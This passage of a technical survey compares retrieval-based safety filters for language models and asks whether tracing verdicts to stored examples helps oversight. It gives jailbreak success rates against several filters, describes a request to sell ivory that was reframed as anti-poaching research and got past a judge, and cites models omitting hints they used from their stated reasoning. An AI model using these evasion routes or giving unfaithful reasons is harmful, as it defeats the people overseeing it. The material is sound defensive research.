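During training, the judge learned to write its verdict, then cite the entries that informed it, then give its reasons. In use, it generates only one token, and the system takes the probability of "unsafe" as the risk score, so the judge never produces the citation or the reasons. Even if it did, they would come after the verdict and could not have influenced it. An operator can see only which four entries were in the prompt, not which of them affected the score, although Chen and colleagues present the retrieved examples and explanations as making decisions interpretable.

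On clean CoPro prompts, Class-RAG and the same Llama model fine-tuned without retrieval both had an area under the precision-recall curve of 1.000, so retrieved examples could not raise the score. The researchers also disguised the prompts in eight ways, including typos, extra spaces and lookalike characters. Averaged over the clean and disguised versions, Class-RAG scored 0.938 and the model without retrieval 0.908. The largest gain was on lookalike characters, where Class-RAG scored 0.805 and the other model 0.697. On a second set of CoPro prompts, which the researchers class as out of distribution, the averages were closer, at 0.920 for Class-RAG and 0.915 for the model without retrieval.

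The gain also depended on the encoder. With an older encoder that Meta had trained for content moderation, the average on the first test set was 0.912, hardly better than without retrieval, and typos hurt Class-RAG more than they hurt the model without retrieval. Disguising text can disrupt retrieval as well as judgment. In one of the paper's samples, stray spaces break up a caption about a clock tower, and the system retrieves entries about an old man telling stories, another old man with a cane, a dancer at a festival and a giggling child.

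### What happened when every label was reversed

Chen and colleagues reversed all the labels in the store, deleted the explanations and ran the judge on CoPro test prompts again. With the original store, it had misjudged only 3 of 17,260 inputs.

| Input | Judged safe, labels reversed | Judged unsafe, labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Truly safe (8,184) | 39 | 8,145 |
| Truly unsafe (9,076) | 1,115 | 7,961 |

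Class-RAG changed its answer from "safe" to "unsafe" on 99.49% of the truly safe inputs, but from "unsafe" to "safe" on only 12.29% of the truly unsafe ones. A judge that relied entirely on the retrieved labels would have reversed nearly all of its answers. Class-RAG followed the labels when they favored blocking, but mostly kept to its training when they favored allowing. As a result, it called 93% of all inputs unsafe.

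The researchers attribute the imbalance to Llama 3's safety training, which they think left the model with memorized unsafe content. The judge's own fine-tuning could also be a cause, since it covered tens of thousands of labeled prompts from the same dataset. The wording of the inputs may matter too, because a harmful request usually contains visible signs of harm that contradict a "safe" label, while only the absence of such signs in a harmless request contradicts an "unsafe" label. The experiment can't separate these causes, or distinguish the effect of the reversed labels from that of the missing explanations.

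The imbalance means that adding examples works better for tightening this judge than for loosening it. New unsafe entries can make it block inputs it used to allow, but new safe entries may not make it allow inputs it learned to classify as dangerous, even if the operator has good reason to permit them. Chen and colleagues leave this weakness to future work. For 88% of truly unsafe inputs, the verdict also stayed the same when every retrieved label was flipped, so those labels did not determine the verdict and cannot explain it.

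How strongly examples steer a language model depends on the model. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that, among GPT-3 and other models of its time, examples with reversed labels often lowered the accuracy of large models but not of small ones. Newer small models do react to reversed labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on hate speech. The model was right 66.4% of the time with no examples, 66.8% with eight correctly labeled ones and 53.7% with eight reversed ones. If it had fully adopted the reversed labels, its accuracy would have fallen to about 33%. The same stored examples may therefore have a different effect after an operator upgrades the judge.

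Even text without labels can change a neural judge's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five neural judges on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages added. The passages changed the judges' verdicts on 10.9% of the requests on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Adding just one passage produced much of the effect. The passages were part of the text being judged, whereas Class-RAG's prompt marks its examples as references, so the 10.9% figure does not apply directly to Class-RAG. Still, a stored example's topic or mere presence could sway a neural judge, while only its label and distance can affect a nearest-neighbor vote.

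### Refusals as examples: Safety Context Retrieval

A service can also skip the separate judge and show the examples to the protected model itself. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one at Meta) describes a system that stores 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. For every new request, the system retrieves up to four of these pairs and puts them in the model's prompt under an instruction to answer safely. The model then answers or refuses.

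When a new jailbreak appears, the operator applies it to a batch of harmful requests, has a well-defended model write the refusals and adds the pairs to the store. The researchers tried this with 100 pairs for each of three attacks. They also compared the system with using the same example refusals for every request. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

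| Attack | No defense | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Already known* | | | |
| GCG (fixed nonsense suffixes) | 34.9 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| Many harmful examples in the prompt | 45.4 | 20.3 | 7.4 |
| PAIR | 33.3 | 21.5 | 15.9 |
| TAP (a tree search over rewritings) | 29.8 | 17.9 | 10.1 |
| *Newly added to the store* | | | |
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
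| ReNeLLM | 58.3 | 20.3 | 9.7 |

Retrieval helped most against attacks that leave a recognizable pattern, such as ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside a task like completing code, and Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that Microsoft described in 2024. Even when the store held only 8 to 16 examples of either attack among thousands of others, nearly all the retrieved pairs were of the right type. PAIR rewrites each request individually and leaves no such pattern, which may be why it kept the highest success rate of the known attacks.

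There is much less evidence about harmless requests. Chen and colleagues checked that the models could still write code, solve school math problems and answer exam questions, and average scores hardly changed. But few of those questions resemble attacks. A model that has just been shown four refusals is most likely to refuse wrongly when a harmless question resembles a harmful one, and the main experiments did not test such questions. The system also needs a lot of graphics memory. Its encoder alone takes 29 gigabytes, about as much as the protected model.

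### Why a store of attacks causes false refusals

A store that holds only attacks returns attacks as the nearest neighbors of every request, including harmless ones. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the closest entries will be requests for help making toxic gas, all labeled unsafe. The judge then reads several examples of requests to block and no example of a similar question that it should answer.

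Adding more attacks makes this worse. Each added attack can shorten the distance from a harmless request to its nearest stored attack, but can't lengthen it. Under a rule that blocks whatever lies within a fixed radius of an attack, each addition can create new false refusals but can't remove any. LADE's false refusals rose after its designers added missed attacks, which fits this pattern. The outcome is less certain with a neural judge, which can discount a misleading neighbor, but the retrieved examples in its prompt are still all attacks.

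In *SafeHarbor*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a system that protects agents, which are language models that act through tools such as web search or email. The system stores prohibitions, each paired with an exemption. A language model writes the prohibition from a harmful task and the exemption from the three nearest harmless tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, the system refused 89.2% of harmful tasks and 9.1% of harmless ones. Without the exemptions, those rates rose to 94.3% and 25.0%. The refusal rate for harmless tasks also rose to 25.0% when the researchers kept the exemptions but built the rules from plainly worded attacks instead of disguised ones.

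A one-sided store, which holds attacks or refusal rules without harmless counterparts, can still produce few false refusals. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classes Retrieval-Augmented Defense (RAD; Yang and colleagues, 2026), which retrieves and re-ranks stored cases, as one of these systems. In *MEMBRANE*'s tests, RAD refused at most 4.4% of harmless requests. It was weaker at catching attacks, which succeeded between 11.3% and 60.6% of the time, depending on the attack. But the harmless requests were mostly easy to recognize as harmless. Human raters gave a sample of them an average of 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how harmful they looked.

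### Membrane's paired cells

Choi and colleagues designed their own system, Membrane, to avoid one-sided stores. It doesn't store past requests as they were. A language model turns each harmful request and a similar harmless one into a "cell", a short structured note with these main fields:

- the attack strategy, chosen from eight named kinds such as persuasion, role-play or encoding, or "other"
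- what the attacker wants the model to do, and the harm that would follow
- conditions that justify blocking
- similar requests that the judge should allow

Cells for agents also describe the action involved, such as sending an email, and when it is safe.

One cell in the paper began with a request for places in South Africa to sell ivory without getting caught. An attack program rewrote it as a question from a researcher who wanted to strengthen anti-poaching work, and the judge let it through. Membrane then wrote a cell about persuasive framing used to obtain operational details of illegal activity. This description could also apply to drugs or fraud, which is why Membrane indexes cells by strategy instead of topic. The harmless side of the cell only repeated the paired request, which asked where to view and photograph elephants legally, so the cell gives the judge a much broader reason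 to block than to allow.

Membrane builds its store from a stream of these pairs. After the judge has ruled on both requests, a language model decides whether to create, revise or delete a cell, or do nothing. Ordinary code then checks the result and rejects near-duplicates and any cells beyond the 200-cell limit.

When a new request arrives, the system retrieves 15 candidate cells. A second language-model step, the retrieval critic, marks each as "applies", "maybe" or "does not apply". The system discards the last group and passes the rest to the judge. This is meant to remove cells that share only names or vocabulary with the request. But if the critic finds no cell that clearly applies, the judge still receives the five nearest, with the critic's marks attached. If the critic would discard everything, the judge still receives the two nearest. The judge therefore gets descriptions of attacks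 even when a harmless request matches nothing in the store.

### Results on HarmBench

Choi and colleagues tested Membrane on 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, each rewritten by six attacks, and on 320 harmless counterparts. They built the store from 80 other harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, then froze it. Qwen3-8B served as judge, critic and protected model. The table compares Membrane with RAD and three fine-tuned judges. All figures are percentages, and an attack counts as successful if the filter lets it through.

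| Attack | Membrane | RAD | GuardReasoner | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 16.0 | 36.9 | 21.3 | 28.4 | 41.6 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 22.3 | 45.9 | 30.9 | 32.8 | 46.9 |
| TAP | 8.2 | 30.0 | 29.1 | 25.0 | 45.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.3 | 11.3 | 60.6 | 50.3 | 28.8 |
| FlipAttack (reversed text) | 0.0 | 31.3 | 7.8 | 35.3 | 45.0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (learned strategies) | 20.5 | 60.6 | 19.1 | 31.6 | 67.2 |
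| False refusal rate | 2.9–6.1 | 2.8–4.4 | 6.9–7.2 | 11.9–12.2 | 3.4 |

Membrane had the lowest attack success rate on every attack except AutoDAN-Turbo. Its lead over GuardReasoner on PAIR and PAP was small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Its big gains were on ReNeLLM and FlipAttack, whose disguises are easy to recognize once a cell describes them. Membrane also had an advantage over the fine-tuned judges because its store already contained cells built from the same six attacks.

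The researchers measured false refusals on two public collections of harmless prompts that look harmful. On XSTest, Qwen3-8B as a judge refused 16.0% of the harmless prompts without the store and 9.1% with it. On the harder OR-Bench-Hard, the rate fell from 56.9% to 33.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on the interactions in the store raised the rates to 26.9% and 65.0%. Llama Guard 3 refused only 2.8% and 18.7%, but it also blocked fewer of XSTest's plainly harmful prompts.

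### What each part of Membrane contributes

Removing one part of Membrane at a time gave these averages, in percent, over the six attacks and the original requests. AgentHarm is a set of tasks for agents.

| Version | HarmBench attacks admitted | HarmBench harmless refused | AgentHarm attacks admitted | AgentHarm harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Membrane | 9.1 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 6.3 |
| No block-and-allow conditions | 10.2 | 5.8 | 19.4 | 20.5 |
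| No learning from pairs | 12.3 | 15.3 | 28.3 | 26.2 |
| No retrieval critic | 12.7 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
| No description of the agent's action | – | – | 20.1 | 17.1 |

Learning from pairs did the most to prevent false refusals, which were about four times as common without it. The retrieval critic mattered less than its role suggests. On HarmBench it reduced missed attacks but slightly increased false refusals, and it raised the time per request from 2.3 seconds to 12.9.

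Choi and colleagues also built a slightly different version of the system step by step, which gives the clearest measurement of the one-sided store problem. On HarmBench, the judge without a store admitted 52.8% of attacks and refused 4.3% of harmless requests. Adding one-sided cells cut the attacks admitted to 15.5% but raised false refusals to 13.7%. Adding fields for harmless cases changed little until the system had real harmless requests to fill them from. False refusals then dropped to 3.7%, with 13.2% of attacks admitted. On AgentHarm, one-sided cells raised false refusals from 14.3% to 27.3%, and learning from pairs lowered them to 13.2%.

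The same experiment included a store of raw examples, in which each entry was just a past request and the judge's verdict on it. This version is closest to a nearest-neighbor filter's store. It reduced false refusals to 1.9% on HarmBench but still admitted 42.4% of attacks. Most of Membrane's protection therefore comes from rules that a language model wrote about past cases, and the judge must interpret those rules as well as the request.

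### Attacks that Membrane still admits

Membrane is weaker at protecting agents. On AgentHarm it stopped nearly all FlipAttack tasks but admitted 53.2% of tasks rewritten by PAP, 44.3% by PAIR and 42.8% by AutoDAN-Turbo. These attacks produce fluent, plausible requests, which Choi and colleagues consider the hardest case for any filter that examines only the input. Without Membrane, the agent accepted at least 96% of these requests.

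The comparison on AgentHarm did not include RAD or the fine-tuned judges. Some of the defenses it did include admitted fewer of these attacks than Membrane, but only by refusing more than half of the harmless tasks. Membrane refused 7% to 14% of those tasks. AGrail came closest to that rate, refusing 28% to 32%, and admitted more attacks of every kind than Membrane.

Counting admitted tasks can also make the protection look better than it is. AgentHarm's grader scores how fully each response carries out the harmful task, from 0 to 100. Under PAIR, the unprotected agent averaged only 21.2 because many rewritten tasks led to little harm. Membrane blocked more than half of the rewritten tasks, but the average fell only to 17.1, so it seems to have blocked mainly tasks that would have scored low anyway. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, it cut the average much more, from 43.1 to 20.6.

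The low false refusal rate on AgentHarm did not carry over to other models. With four other open models, the system refused between 11% and 48% of harmless tasks. The largest of them, Qwen3-32B, let through fewer attacks than Qwen3-8B but refused at least 35% of harmless tasks under every attack.

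## Does tracing a decision to examples make oversight easier?

A nearest-neighbor filter can log the stored examples it counted, and a retrieval-fed judge can log the ones it read. Developers of both designs present this traceability as an aid to oversight. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. The logged examples caused the decision.
2. A person can tell from those examples whether the decision was right.
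3. A person can correct the filter by editing the store, and can foresee what else the edit will change.
4. The people responsible for oversight can inspect the store.

### Did the examples cause the decision?

For a plain vote, anyone can check how a neighbor affected the decision by deleting it and recomputing the score. The request in the worked example had unsafe neighbors at distances 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 and safe ones at 0.20 and 0.25, which gave a risk score of 0.69. Suppose the sixth-nearest example is safe, at distance 0.32. If the operator deletes the closest unsafe example, the sixth enters the vote and the score falls to 0.45. A filter with a threshold of 0.50 would now allow the request. If the sixth example were unsafe, the score would be 0.59 and the filter would still block the request.

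A log of the five neighbors is enough to reproduce the decision, but to work out what would have reversed it, the operator also has to log a few examples beyond the first *k*. Near-copies make this harder. If the store holds forty rewordings of one attack, deleting any one of them changes nothing because another takes its place. A test that deletes them one at a time would show no effect from any of them, even though together they caused the block.

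An operator can also delete an entry from a retrieval-fed judge's prompt and rerun the judge. This shows whether the entry affected the verdict, but not how the judge used it. Often the entry will have had little effect. Class-RAG, for example, kept 88% of its verdicts on unsafe inputs when its developers reversed every label.

In both designs the encoder selected the examples, and examples it scores as similar may not look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed this with ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares patches of a new picture with patches from its training pictures. On a clean photograph of a bird, the network matched the head with a stored patch of another bird's head. After the researchers added noise too faint for people to see, the network still named the species correctly but matched the same stored head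 with the bird's stomach, at an even higher similarity.

In their other experiment, which needed no attacker, they compressed the training pictures of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, then tested the network on compressed and uncompressed versions of the same photographs. The two versions look almost alike to a person, but similarity scores fell sharply when the compression was missing. The network had learned to use traces of the file format, and the matched patches did not show this. A text encoder could likewise rely on length, formatting or the habits of one dataset's writers, and the neighbors it returned would still appear to match in meaning.

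### What a judge's written reasons are worth

A neural judge can state in writing what was dangerous about a request, which a list of neighbors can't do, but the stated reason may not be what led to the judge's decision.

LR-Guard learned to reconstruct its reasoning on demand by imitating a teacher model. The teacher writes out the most plausible harmless reading of a request, then the most plausible harmful reading, then a comparison of the two. Islam and colleagues trained LR-Guard to compress these stages into 32 internal tokens, and trained a separate component to turn the tokens back into the teacher's text. The same tokens feed the verdict, so the text is at least partly connected to it. But the researchers scored the reconstructions by how closely their meaning matched the teacher's text. A high score shows that LR-Guard imitates the teacher well, but it could still have reached its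 verdict in a different way.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted biases in language models' prompts, for example by making "A" the right answer to every sample question. The models followed the bias but hardly ever mentioned it in their fluent explanations. Those models are obsolete, but in 2025 Anthropic found a similar failing in models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a planted hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it used one.

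A reviewer can test some of a judge's reasons instead of trusting them. For instance, LR-Guard lists the words it flags as unsafe in a prompt, and the reviewer can delete those words and run the judge again. This is roughly like deleting neighbors, but removing words may leave a sentence unlike the judge's normal inputs.

### Can people judge a decision from its examples?

Most of the evidence comes from 2021–2023 studies that used pictures of birds, dogs and everyday objects. Their classifiers are long out of date, but the studies measured how people use examples, which has probably changed less.

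Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) recruited 320 lay people for *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Each saw a picture with the classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. One group also saw the three nearest training pictures with that label. On everyday objects, the neighbors raised participants' accuracy from 72.4% to 76.1%. On dog breeds, they lowered it from 61.7% to 57.2%, because the neighbors often showed a breed almost identical to the true one.

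A third of the pictures were adversarial, meaning the researchers had invisibly altered them to fool the classifier, and these pictures account for much of the harm. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown neighbors were right 82.9% of the time, which was better than every other group of users and the classifier alone (81.1%). Safety reviewers' work is closer to the adversarial case, since many of the inputs they see come from people trying to cause a wrong verdict.

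In that study a neural network made the decisions and the researchers looked up the neighbors afterwards, so the neighbors had no effect on the decisions. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested a nearest-neighbor classifier that decided by a vote among 20 training pictures. They showed people up to five of those pictures that had the winning label. The roughly 60 participants who used this classifier on birds caught 33.2% of its errors, while people who saw no examples caught 41.2% of an ordinary neural network's errors.

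The display may be to blame, because it left out every neighbor labeled as another species and so showed people only evidence for the prediction. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a remedy on 60 people. One group saw five examples of the predicted species, and the other saw one example from each of the five most likely species.

The table compares how often people accepted correct and incorrect labels, because people can catch more errors just by rejecting more labels of every kind. The last column gives the difference in percentage points, and zero would mean that people could not tell correct labels from incorrect ones. The table includes two systems from *HIVE*, a study described below.

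| Study and what people saw | Accepted right labels | Accepted wrong labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2022: no examples | 90% | 59% | 31 |
| Same study: neighbors that voted for the label | 96% | 67% | 30 |
| Same study: neighbors with matching details marked | 86% | 47% | 39 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2023: predicted species only | 91% | 78% | 13 |
| Same study: five likeliest species | 80% | 51% | 29 |
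| *HIVE*, 2021: ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 20 |
| *HIVE*, 2021: ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 3 |

In the 2022 study, seeing the nearest neighbors made people accept more labels, both correct and wrong, but did not help them tell the two apart. Each group saw a different classifier's decisions, so a difference of a point or two between groups means little. Examples of rival species made people more suspicious in general, so they rejected more correct labels. But these examples also more than doubled the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong labels.

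A safety filter that stores both safe and unsafe examples can easily show the reviewer the nearest of each side by side, whatever its verdict. Filters that store only attacks, such as LADE, can't do this.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 people each. The systems they tested included ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which passes a picture down a decision tree and looks for a stored patch at each step. Participants accepted more than half of each system's wrong labels. They also rated how alike the matched patches looked, and for ProtoTree their ratings had a correlation of just 0.06 with the system's own scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Participants still liked having explanations. They would switch to a system without any only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

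*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for hiding the similarity scores and sorting the patches by class, so people did not see the evidence as the classifier used it. It also considers fine-grained ratings of vague qualities unreliable. These objections are fair for the similarity ratings but matter less for the finding that people accepted wrong labels, though people might have accepted fewer if they had seen the scores.

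### Examples from text and tables

One small study is closer to a safety reviewer's work, and its results are better. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people either to guess a person's profession from an online biography or to guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants first worked alone, then repeated the same cases with a model's prediction. For half the cases, they also saw the two most similar training cases, each with its true answer and the model's prediction for it.

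Participants' accuracy on biographies rose from 60.0% when they worked alone to 71.2% with examples, and on incomes from 61.1% to 71.1%. The model was right on 62.5% of the cases. Copying the nearest case's true answer would have given participants only 60% on biographies and 63% on incomes, so they were reasoning about the examples. The researchers call these figures exploratory. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and going through the cases a second time may itself have helped a little.

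The examples helped participants most when they showed that the model was unreliable on similar cases. When the model was wrong about the new case, participants reached the right answer 20 times out of 23 if it had also been wrong about both similar cases, but only 9 times out of 33 if it had been right about both.

Nearest-neighbor filters don't normally show whether they would classify each neighbor correctly, but they could. The filter would remove each neighbor from the store in turn, classify it using the remaining examples, and compare the result with its label. If it misclassified three of the five neighbors, a reviewer would have good reason to doubt the verdict. This check requires little extra computation.

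Examples help less when they differ from the new case in many ways at once. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from property valuers, who start from the price of a similar house and adjust it for each difference. If an extra thousand square feet adds $20,000 and each mile from downtown subtracts $5,000, they can use a $500,000 house to estimate that one 500 square feet larger and three miles farther out is worth $495,000. The paper's system adjusts one attribute at a time, following the AI model's own predictions at each step. In the paper's user studies, people were more accurate with these stepwise adjustments than with unadjusted examples or adjustments made along a straight line.

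A comparable display for a text filter would show a stored request changing into the new one through small edits, with the risk score after each. The reviewer could see which edit moved the score across the threshold. This is harder with text than with house prices because a sentence has no fixed list of attributes and some intermediate sentences would make no sense.

In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), 25 professional moderators who review posts for Snapchat judged posts from a public dataset. Structured explanations made them faster, but those explanations were not stored examples, and faster review is a benefit only if moderators stay as accurate.

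### Correcting the filter by editing the store

Adding an example takes effect at once, but its side effects can be hard to predict. Suppose a filter represents each request as a point on a line and takes a vote among the three nearest stored examples. In the region for questions about household chemicals, it has safe examples at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 and unsafe ones at 0.60 and 0.80. An attack at 0.48 gets through because two of its three nearest examples are safe. The operator adds the attack as an unsafe example and, when customers complain, adds a harmless question at 0.44 as a safe one.

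| Request | Original store | Attack added | Harmless question also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, at 0.38 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Harmless, at 0.42 | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Harmless, at 0.45 | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Attack, at 0.48 | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

The first addition caught the attack but also blocked two harmless requests, one of them very close to a stored safe example. It lowered the threshold for blocking from 0.50, halfway between the examples at 0.20 and 0.80, to 0.40, halfway between those at 0.20 and 0.60. The operator had changed none of these examples, and so could not have predicted the result by looking at the new example alone. The second addition allowed the harmless requests but also let the attack through again, even though the store contained an identical attack with the correct label.

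Weighting votes by 1/*d* would give the right verdict on all four requests after both additions, as long as the program lets an exact match decide. An attack reworded so that it falls at 0.46 would still get through.

The side effects of an edit are nevertheless easier to check in a nearest-neighbor filter than in a trained judge. An added example can change the verdict on a request only if it is closer to the request than the current *k*th neighbor or, under a fixed-radius rule, if it lies within the radius. An operator who keeps a log of past requests can therefore find all the ones an edit might affect, recompute their verdicts, and read those that change before deploying the edit. Retraining a neural judge might change its verdict on any request. Its operator can run the same log through the new version but cannot tell in advance which requests to look at.

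This check covers only requests like those in the log. It also works less well for filters such as kNNGuard, in which every edit slightly shifts all the distances. Where examples are sparse, the *k*th neighbor may be far away, so adding a single example can change verdicts on largely unrelated requests.

Editing the stored examples can also change the decisions of neural judges that retrieve them. Chen and colleagues tested Class-RAG on I2P++, a set of image prompts unlike its training data, and its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.229. After they added stored examples from outside datasets, the figure rose to 0.791 with no retraining. They estimate that such a change takes minutes to hours, while retraining takes days or weeks. The test was favorable because the new examples came from the same collections as the test prompts. All the safe prompts in I2P++ are also photo captions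 from another dataset, so the added examples may have helped the judge recognize captions as much as harm.

Editing the examples may also teach people about the filter. Zhang and colleagues cite a user study in which people better understood an AI system's strengths and limitations when they could interactively edit neighboring examples.

### Can anyone inspect the store?

At 15 seconds per entry, a person could read kNNGuard's store of 100 prompts in about 25 minutes. At the same speed, Class-RAG's 7,050 entries would take 29 hours, and the 50,000 refusals in Safety Context Retrieval would take more than 200 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work.

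Reviewers can check a random sample instead of every entry. If they check 300 entries and find no wrong labels, the share of wrong labels in the whole store is probably below 1%. Class-RAG's store could still contain about 70 wrong labels, and the sample would have only a 4% chance of including any particular bad entry. Sampling can therefore show that a store is mostly sound, but it is a poor way to find a single planted entry. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as wrong. Chen and colleagues note that people who label content for moderation often interpret the same guidelines differently, especially in borderline cases.

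Some stores of examples are almost impossible to inspect. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, detects known images of child sexual abuse. It reduces each picture to a hash, a short numerical fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the file, and reports a match if the hash is close enough to one on a list. This makes it a nearest-neighbor filter with a fixed radius and only unsafe examples. Possessing the original images is a crime in most countries, so an outside auditor cannot check what the entries show. The organizations that maintain the lists also restrict access to the hashes, because anyone who had them could alter a picture until it no longer matched.

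Apple ran into this problem in August 2021, when it proposed to check photos on customers' devices against a list of hashes before the photos reached its cloud storage. Critics feared that governments would demand that Apple add other images to the list, such as political ones. In place of inspection, Apple said it would use only hashes that at least two child-safety organizations in different countries had supplied, examine an account only after about 30 matches, and publish a checksum so that people could confirm that every device had the same list. But people could not use the checksum to learn which pictures the hashes came from. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

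Regulators also rely on trusted institutions. The British regulator Ofcom, in codes of practice it brought into force in 2025, asks many services to match images against such lists. It says the hashes should come from a body with expertise in identifying the material and procedures for correcting mistakes.

Stores of jailbreaks raise a milder version of the same conflict. Publishing one would let outsiders check the labels, but it would also give attackers working attacks and a way to search for requests that lie far from every entry. An operator can instead let a few auditors read the store under a confidentiality agreement, but the public then has to trust the auditors' findings.

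### Deciding by precedent

Some researchers think a set of decided cases expresses values better than a list of rules. *Case Repositories* (2023), an OpenAI-funded project, describes a process in which experts, members of the public and language models assemble cases, along with judgments about how an AI system should respond. The cases would supplement a written constitution like the one behind Anthropic's classifiers.

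*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people who disagree about principles, or about what a principle means, can often agree on what to do in a particular case. A collection of such agreements could guide an AI system in more detail than broad principles, and would leave less for the company or majority that wrote those principles to decide. The article traces the idea to the common law and to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's defense of reasoning by analogy. Its author has since begun working with the researchers who developed the approach.

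Legal philosophers have long objected to reasoning by analogy because any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others. A precedent therefore settles nothing until someone decides which respects matter, and that decision looks a lot like a principle. Courts can explain the decision in written opinions, including why an earlier case does not apply. A nearest-neighbor filter instead relies on the similarity its encoder computes, which comes with no explanation. A neural judge given retrieved examples can weigh the differences between two cases in writing, but the reasons it gives may be unreliable.

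A test on real moderation decisions found little advantage for precedents. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave three models either the written policy of the social network Bluesky or examples of posts that its moderation service had acted on, along with some safe posts. The table shows results on randomly chosen posts when the examples were picked as typical of each kind of violation.

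| Model | Precision, policy | Precision, examples | Recall, policy | Recall, examples | F1, policy | F1, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gemini | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| GPT | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Two of the models found many more violations when given examples, but their flags were also wrong more often, and F1 hardly improved for any model. The examples mostly made the models more likely to flag posts. Bluesky's own service caught only 12% of the violations in the random posts, although everything it flagged broke the rules. Precedents from such a service are reliable, but they cannot include the kinds of violation it overlooks.

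### Which kinds of oversight benefit

Tracing decisions to examples helps most with finding wrong labels. A program can classify each stored example using all the others and list the ones whose labels disagree with their neighbors'. It can also count how often each example contributed to a verdict that a reviewer later overturned. Either method narrows thousands of examples to a few dozen worth reading. Some of these will be correctly labeled but badly placed by the encoder, which is also useful to know. Developers of a neural judge can search its training data for wrong labels too, but they cannot look up the few examples that produced a bad verdict.

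How much examples help someone review a single decision depends on how they are displayed. The log lets a reviewer confirm that the filter calculated correctly, but that is seldom in doubt, and it doesn't settle whether the request was dangerous. Seeing only neighbors that support the verdict can make a reviewer worse at spotting errors. In the study by Chen and colleagues, some participants deliberately formed their own opinion before looking at the model's output. A review process could require this by showing the request alone first, then the nearest examples of both labels.

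Auditing coverage means checking whether the store has examples for everything the filter is supposed to handle. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a survey, recommends that systems based on similar cases report the coverage and diversity of their examples, the quality of the neighbors and the effect of editing them. For a safety filter, an auditor could count the safe and unsafe examples under each policy rule, then measure how far real requests lie from their nearest example. Even a rule with many examples may be poorly covered if they are all worded alike. A short distance is reassuring only if the encoder separates harmful requests from harmless ones in that region.

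Appeals are the hardest case. If the filter blocks a nurse's question about overdoses, the nurse would learn little from hearing that it resembled five stored requests, and the operator may be unable to show those requests because they contain attacks or other customers' words. The nurse needs a reason that refers to the policy and someone with the authority to overrule the filter. The log can help that person find out what went wrong. If the appeal succeeds, the operator can add the question to the store as a safe example, but should then check that the filter now allows it, since one safe example can still be outvoted.

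## When inputs no longer resemble the stored examples

A nearest-neighbor vote always gives a verdict, and its risk score does not show how close the neighbors are overall, even when the votes are weighted by 1/*d*. If every distance in the worked example were four times as large, every weight would shrink to a quarter, and the risk score would still be 0.69. The farthest neighbor would then be at a cosine distance of 1.20, pointing partly away from the request.

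A distance limit keeps the filter from matching a request to stored examples that don't resemble it. The filter measures the distance from the request to the nearest stored example, or the *k*th nearest, and reports "no match" if that distance is above the limit. Using the *k*th nearest is safer because a single stray example near the request isn't enough to satisfy the limit.

The operator then has to decide what happens to unmatched requests. LADE lets them through, including new kinds of attack. The export-control filter blocks them, which would refuse too many harmless requests on a general service. If the limit is set so that 95% of harmless requests have a match, blocking the rest gives a false refusal rate of 5%, a hundred times the 0.05% that Anthropic reports for its classifiers. The remaining option is to send unmatched requests to a neural judge or a person. Either can at least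 read the request, though this takes time and the request may be unfamiliar to them too.

### Does distance reveal unfamiliar inputs?

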